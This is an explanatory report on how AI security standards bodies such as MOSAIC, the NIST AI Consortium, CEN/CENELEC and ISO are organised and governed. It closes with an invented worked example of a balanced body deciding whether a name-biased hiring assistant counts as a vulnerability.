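The organisations that write AI security guidance have had trouble agreeing with each other. A practitioner could open ten documents from ten respected bodies and find ten definitions of "AI risk", according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). On 21 April 2026, several of these bodies met in Arlington, Virginia, and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). SANS, which trains security professionals, hosted the meeting with the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes free guidance on AI security.

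MOSAIC's eight founding members are the Center for Internet Security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI, NIST, SANS and two OWASP projects (Center for Internet Security, *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation*, 2026). The meeting was by invitation and followed Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. According to MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization*, academics, journalists and officials helped choose priorities.

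The founders agreed in one afternoon to coordinate, remain independent and avoid creating more committees. Membership is open to "any mature initiative working seriously on AI security". A union representing job applicants would probably not qualify, since it doesn't write security guidance. It could still comment, because OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the group's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, invites outsiders to join discussions and make suggestions.

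The following month, Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange and led the meeting, described his expectations to OWASP's board in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026). He expected at least a map of existing initiatives and a short list of issues to align on, such as terminology. At best, many organisations would come to speak with "one voice". Although the project was meant to reduce fragmentation, he also asked the board to approve it quickly, before another member could set up a rival page.

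At the launch, the AI Exchange contributed a test version of a common taxonomy. It runs on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that links related terms and security measures across different standards. For example, a hospital's security manager who looked up prompt injection could follow links to the relevant parts of several documents. This saves time and helps the manager discover sooner when two documents define "risk" differently, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

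At its launch, MOSAIC also set out to agree on definitions of safety, security and risk. Its *Roadmap* lists shared definitions as in progress, along with a standard template for describing each initiative and a first joint topic, the identity of AI agents. It gives 1 August 2026 as the target for a charter, which would commit the member institutions and not only the individuals who came to Arlington. In June the GitHub page had no published releases. The three terms do not include "vulnerability", so the definitions might make flaw C, the biased hiring assistant, a matter of safety without settling whether it is a vulnerability.

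Meanwhile, members have continued their own work. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to security measures in 25 frameworks. It serves much of MOSAIC's purpose, but OWASP's GenAI project published it under its own name. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Mission and Scope* includes plans for another taxonomy of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard. New groups also keep forming. In July 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared defences for AI agents. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it launched without several of the industry's leading companies.

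### The NIST consortium

NIST's own consortium began with a much wider membership. NIST founded it to bring together AI developers and users, researchers and civil society organisations, according to NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*. The first membership list, published in February 2024, had more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also included the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labour body, as a provisional member, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which runs the AVID catalogue. Other members were the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS, and Workday and Eightfold AI, which sell hiring software. The list covered nearly everyone needed for an argument about flaw C but did not include the applicants.

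The consortium's stated purpose has changed twice since then. The 2023 wording below comes from ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023), and the later versions are on NIST's pages.

| Date | What the consortium's measurements should promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
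| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence" |

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. Its new goals include promoting American AI technology. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of the Trump administration's wider shift on AI, in which the administration had already turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

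NIST announced six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", thorough early versions of standards that NIST passes to private-sector standards bodies. Another prepares templates for documenting data, models and tests, which could include a place to list known flaws. A group on bias and other limitations works with IARPA, an intelligence research agency, and focuses on language models for intelligence analysis. None of the six has the stated task of defining AI vulnerabilities or grading their severity.

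Unions and civil rights groups may still be members despite the change of name, since existing members only have to sign an amendment, and NIST expects much of the earlier work to continue. But NIST's October 2026 request for expertise includes security vulnerabilities, psychometrics and economic analysis, and does not mention fairness or civil rights. A group that knows how discrimination affects applicants would have to present itself as having some other expertise.

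Members also accept limits on what they can say. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement permits a single standard statement about the consortium, and members must send NIST drafts of opinion pieces for clearance before publishing them. A union that thought a task group had ignored its objection could not freely say so in public. The consortium also excludes individuals, and NIST screens every organisation that applies.

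### How the two bodies compare

Neither MOSAIC nor the NIST consortium presents itself as a consensus standards body, so neither breaks its own rules by falling short of the five attributes. The comparison still shows what each would need to change before settling a dispute over criteria.

| Attribute | MOSAIC | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Partial: invitation-only launch, but outsiders can comment online | Partial: suitable organisations can apply, but only members receive the full list of activities |
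| Balance | Weak: the founders all produce security guidance | Good range in 2024, but first-come, first-served selection does nothing to preserve it |
| Due process | Depends on the charter | Weak: NIST can change the activities and restricts public statements |
| Appeals | None on the roadmap | None in the FAQs |
| Consensus | Members agreed to coordinate but remain free to ignore the results | Other bodies decide what to do with the zero drafts |

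Poor balance among members matters even when a body only prepares material for others. Whoever writes the first draft decides which questions it covers, and later participants may spend all their time correcting its details. For example, if a zero draft defined vulnerabilities only in terms of attackers, a civil rights group would have to persuade a committee to reopen a question that everyone else considered settled.

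One person can also have influence in several bodies. Van der Veer, who led MOSAIC's founding meeting, also co-edits the security standard for the EU's AI Act and is OWASP's official liaison to the European standards bodies, according to his OWASP conference biography. He is also Chief AI Officer of the company Software Improvement Group. These overlapping roles make consistent terms more likely, but if he were mistaken about a definition, the same mistake could appear in several documents that seem to confirm each other.

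### European and international standards bodies

European law gives some outside groups a formal place in drafting. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act. Once the Commission accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The people who write the standard therefore help decide what the law requires in practice.

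The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations, which cast the formal votes. EU law requires the European bodies to encourage participation by small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups, and the EU helps fund organisations that represent them. These organisations can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they can't vote. At ISO, national bodies also vote, and approved liaison organisations can comment. Rejected job applicants who wanted to influence an AI standard would have to go through a trade union or consumer federation, or persuade their national body to adopt their position.

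OWASP's experience as a liaison shows that timing can matter more than the right to comment. In May 2024, van der Veer told OWASP's board that work on two sets of product security standards was so advanced that there was "Probably no time for influence" (van der Veer, 2024, *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*). Those standards supported EU laws on radio equipment and cyber resilience, not the AI Act, but any group that learns of a standard late has the same problem. Large companies can pay staff to follow dozens of committees from the start.

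OWASP had more success with AI. According to OWASP's *AI Exchange*, its guidance shaped both the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the AI Act. This is evidence, though from OWASP itself, that a non-profit can influence a formal committee without a vote. The *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". OWASP also represents people who secure software. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer argued that involving them keeps standards "practical and fair", but a security engineer's idea of fairness may differ from an applicant's.

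The process is slow. The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025, and in November 2026 OWASP still called the security standard a draft. Consultation may be one reason, but the committees were also writing about technology that changed while they worked.

### Hazard levels set by government

Some proposals would have the government set the criteria itself. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, companies now decide which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and too often put profit first. The plan would give federal agencies six months to write a hazard scale. It would also place independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks, and penalize developers that hide known risks.

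An agency can make its criteria compulsory, and it can meet a deadline more easily than a committee that has to resolve every serious objection. But in the US, Circular A-119 directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be impractical or conflict with the law. Officials could argue that waiting years for a consensus on dangerous models is impractical, or Congress could order the agencies to write the scale.

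Whoever sets the levels must also decide how to measure them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed federal rules for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Policymakers would have to do most of the work of specifying these. A government hazard scale would have the same problem, because an official can declare that Level 3 models need strong safeguards without knowing how to tell whether a model belongs in Level 3.

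China already combines official direction with expert drafting. Its national cybersecurity standards committee produced *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework, which includes principles for grading AI risks, is the third version in three years, so the process is quick. The preface lists specialist institutions, research institutes and companies as participants, but no consumer groups or unions.

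Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments build on standards and practices from industry but keep authority over the requirements. This division of labour makes sense if a mixed body works out how to measure a flaw and elected governments decide how much risk the public should accept. But if "industry practice" means whatever the largest companies already do, officials would start from criteria that suit those companies.

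### Competition law and dominance

Competition law applies whenever rivals agree on how to behave. Developers that jointly agreed to withhold a feature, or to stop buying from a company with weak safeguards, could break the law even if their aim was safety. Publishing a definition that each company can choose to adopt is much less risky. EU competition guidelines also favour voluntary standards developed through an open, transparent process.

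In the United States, only standards bodies with all five attributes qualify for legal protection under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must weigh the competitive benefits of such a body's work against its harms, and the body can limit the damages it might have to pay by notifying the authorities. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, so a developer's lawyers may still want to attend the body's meetings.

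The Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows why open membership without balance is dangerous. The National Fire Protection Association, which anyone could join, was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Open membership allowed steel conduit makers to pack the meeting by recruiting 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The court ruled that the steel company behind the plan was not immune from antitrust liability.

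A limit on each interest's share of the votes would prevent this, but large firms have other advantages. They can send engineers to every drafting session and offer test results that nobody else can afford to produce. Some groups also sell different levels of membership. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has Premier, General and Associate memberships under its charter, all open only to existing corporate members of the Linux Foundation.

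The time spent participating can cost a member more than the membership fee. Members of the original NIST consortium paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. If a small charity's representative spent five hours a week on the work at $40 an hour, the time would cost 5 × 52 × $40 = $10,400 a year, more than ten times the fee. A mixed body that wants to keep such charities involved should therefore pay for their time, preferably from a common fund so that no single company can withdraw the money after a vote it dislikes.

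### Speed and secrecy

Drafting can take longer than a model stays in use. The CVE Program's AI group took about eighteen months to produce a draft playbook, and by then developers had replaced many of the models it had started with. A body can reduce this problem by separating the criteria that should last from the details that need frequent updates. The definition of a vulnerability could go through the full process every few years, while a smaller balanced group updates the list of attacks or the test thresholds every few months. Users would then have to cite the date of the list as well as the version of the standard.

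Regulations may lag behind even when the standards they cite are updated quickly. Under Circular A-119, a federal agency can decline a newer version of a standard if the added costs of compliance outweigh the benefits, and many commenters supported reviewing regulations every three to five years. A law that cites the 2026 edition of a jailbreak test could therefore still refer to that edition long after attackers have changed their methods.

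Due process gives participants access to the arguments against their position, but in disputes about AI flaws the evidence may be a working attack on an unrepaired system. Publishing it could harm users, but if it is withheld, most members would have to vote on evidence they had not seen. One compromise is to let a few reviewers representing different interests examine the evidence in confidence and publish a summary of their findings. The body would release the full evidence after a repair or an agreed date, unless doing so would still help attackers.

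Companies also keep what they learn from incidents to themselves. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* invited comments on a way to share this knowledge. It cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme that lets the aviation industry learn from accidents. Such a scheme could give a standards body evidence about causes without naming the company involved. It would be less useful to someone harmed by an AI system, who needs to know which company to complain to.

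### An illustration: is flaw C a vulnerability?

In this invented example, a mixed body has 24 voting members, four from each of six groups: developers, deployers, security and risk professionals, outside researchers, public bodies and representatives of affected people. A proposal needs 16 votes, and it fails if all four members of any group maintain the same substantial objection.

1. **Question.** The body publishes a question in plain language: "Is it a vulnerability if a hiring assistant ranks equally qualified people lower because of their names, when nobody has attacked it?" It explains that a yes would require vendors to accept reports and employers to respond to them. Anyone has 60 days to submit evidence.

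2. **Evidence.** An auditor submits the results of a paired-application test, in which the favoured group's name ranked higher in 600 of 1,000 pairs. The vendor replies that recruiters check every ranking. Two reviewers, one from a university and one from a union, examine the vendor's confidential records and find that recruiters rarely change the order. A civil rights group collects accounts from rejected applicants, and the body pays for its time.

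3. **Draft.** A drafting group with one person from each interest proposes that flaw C is a vulnerability, because it is a condition that may lead to harm. The draft gives reasons and links to the evidence.

4. **Objections.** Members and the public have 45 days to respond. Security professionals object that the label would send reports to teams with no authority over hiring. Employers fear that tiny random differences would count. Applicants' representatives reply that companies would treat anything less than a "vulnerability" as optional. The body publishes all the objections with an answer to each.

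5. **Decision.** The first vote is 20 to 4, well above the 16 votes required, but the four opponents are all the security professionals, so there is no consensus. The drafters revise the text. Flaw C is now a vulnerability but not a *security* vulnerability, so it gets an identifier outside the CVE Program, and reports go to the vendor and the employer's hiring department. To exclude random differences, a test must use at least 1,000 pairs, and the favoured name must rank higher in more than 52% of them even at the low end of the margin of error. In the auditor's test, the low end is about 57%. The second vote is 22 to 2, with one developer and one employer opposed for different reasons. The body adopts the text and publishes their reasons.

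6. **Appeal.** A vendor complains that the decision is wrong and that it had only 20 days to study the revised draft, although the rules promise 30. Three people who took no part in the decision hear the appeal. They reject the first complaint because appeals cover only procedure, but they uphold the second and suspend the decision for ten more days of comments. Nobody raises a new objection, and the members confirm the text.

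7. **Review date.** The body will review the decision after twelve months, or sooner if new evidence shows that the 52% threshold misses serious bias. It will count the reports received, the assistants repaired and the past applicants whom employers reassessed. If employers have repaired their assistants but reassessed nobody, the applicants' representatives can make that the next published question.
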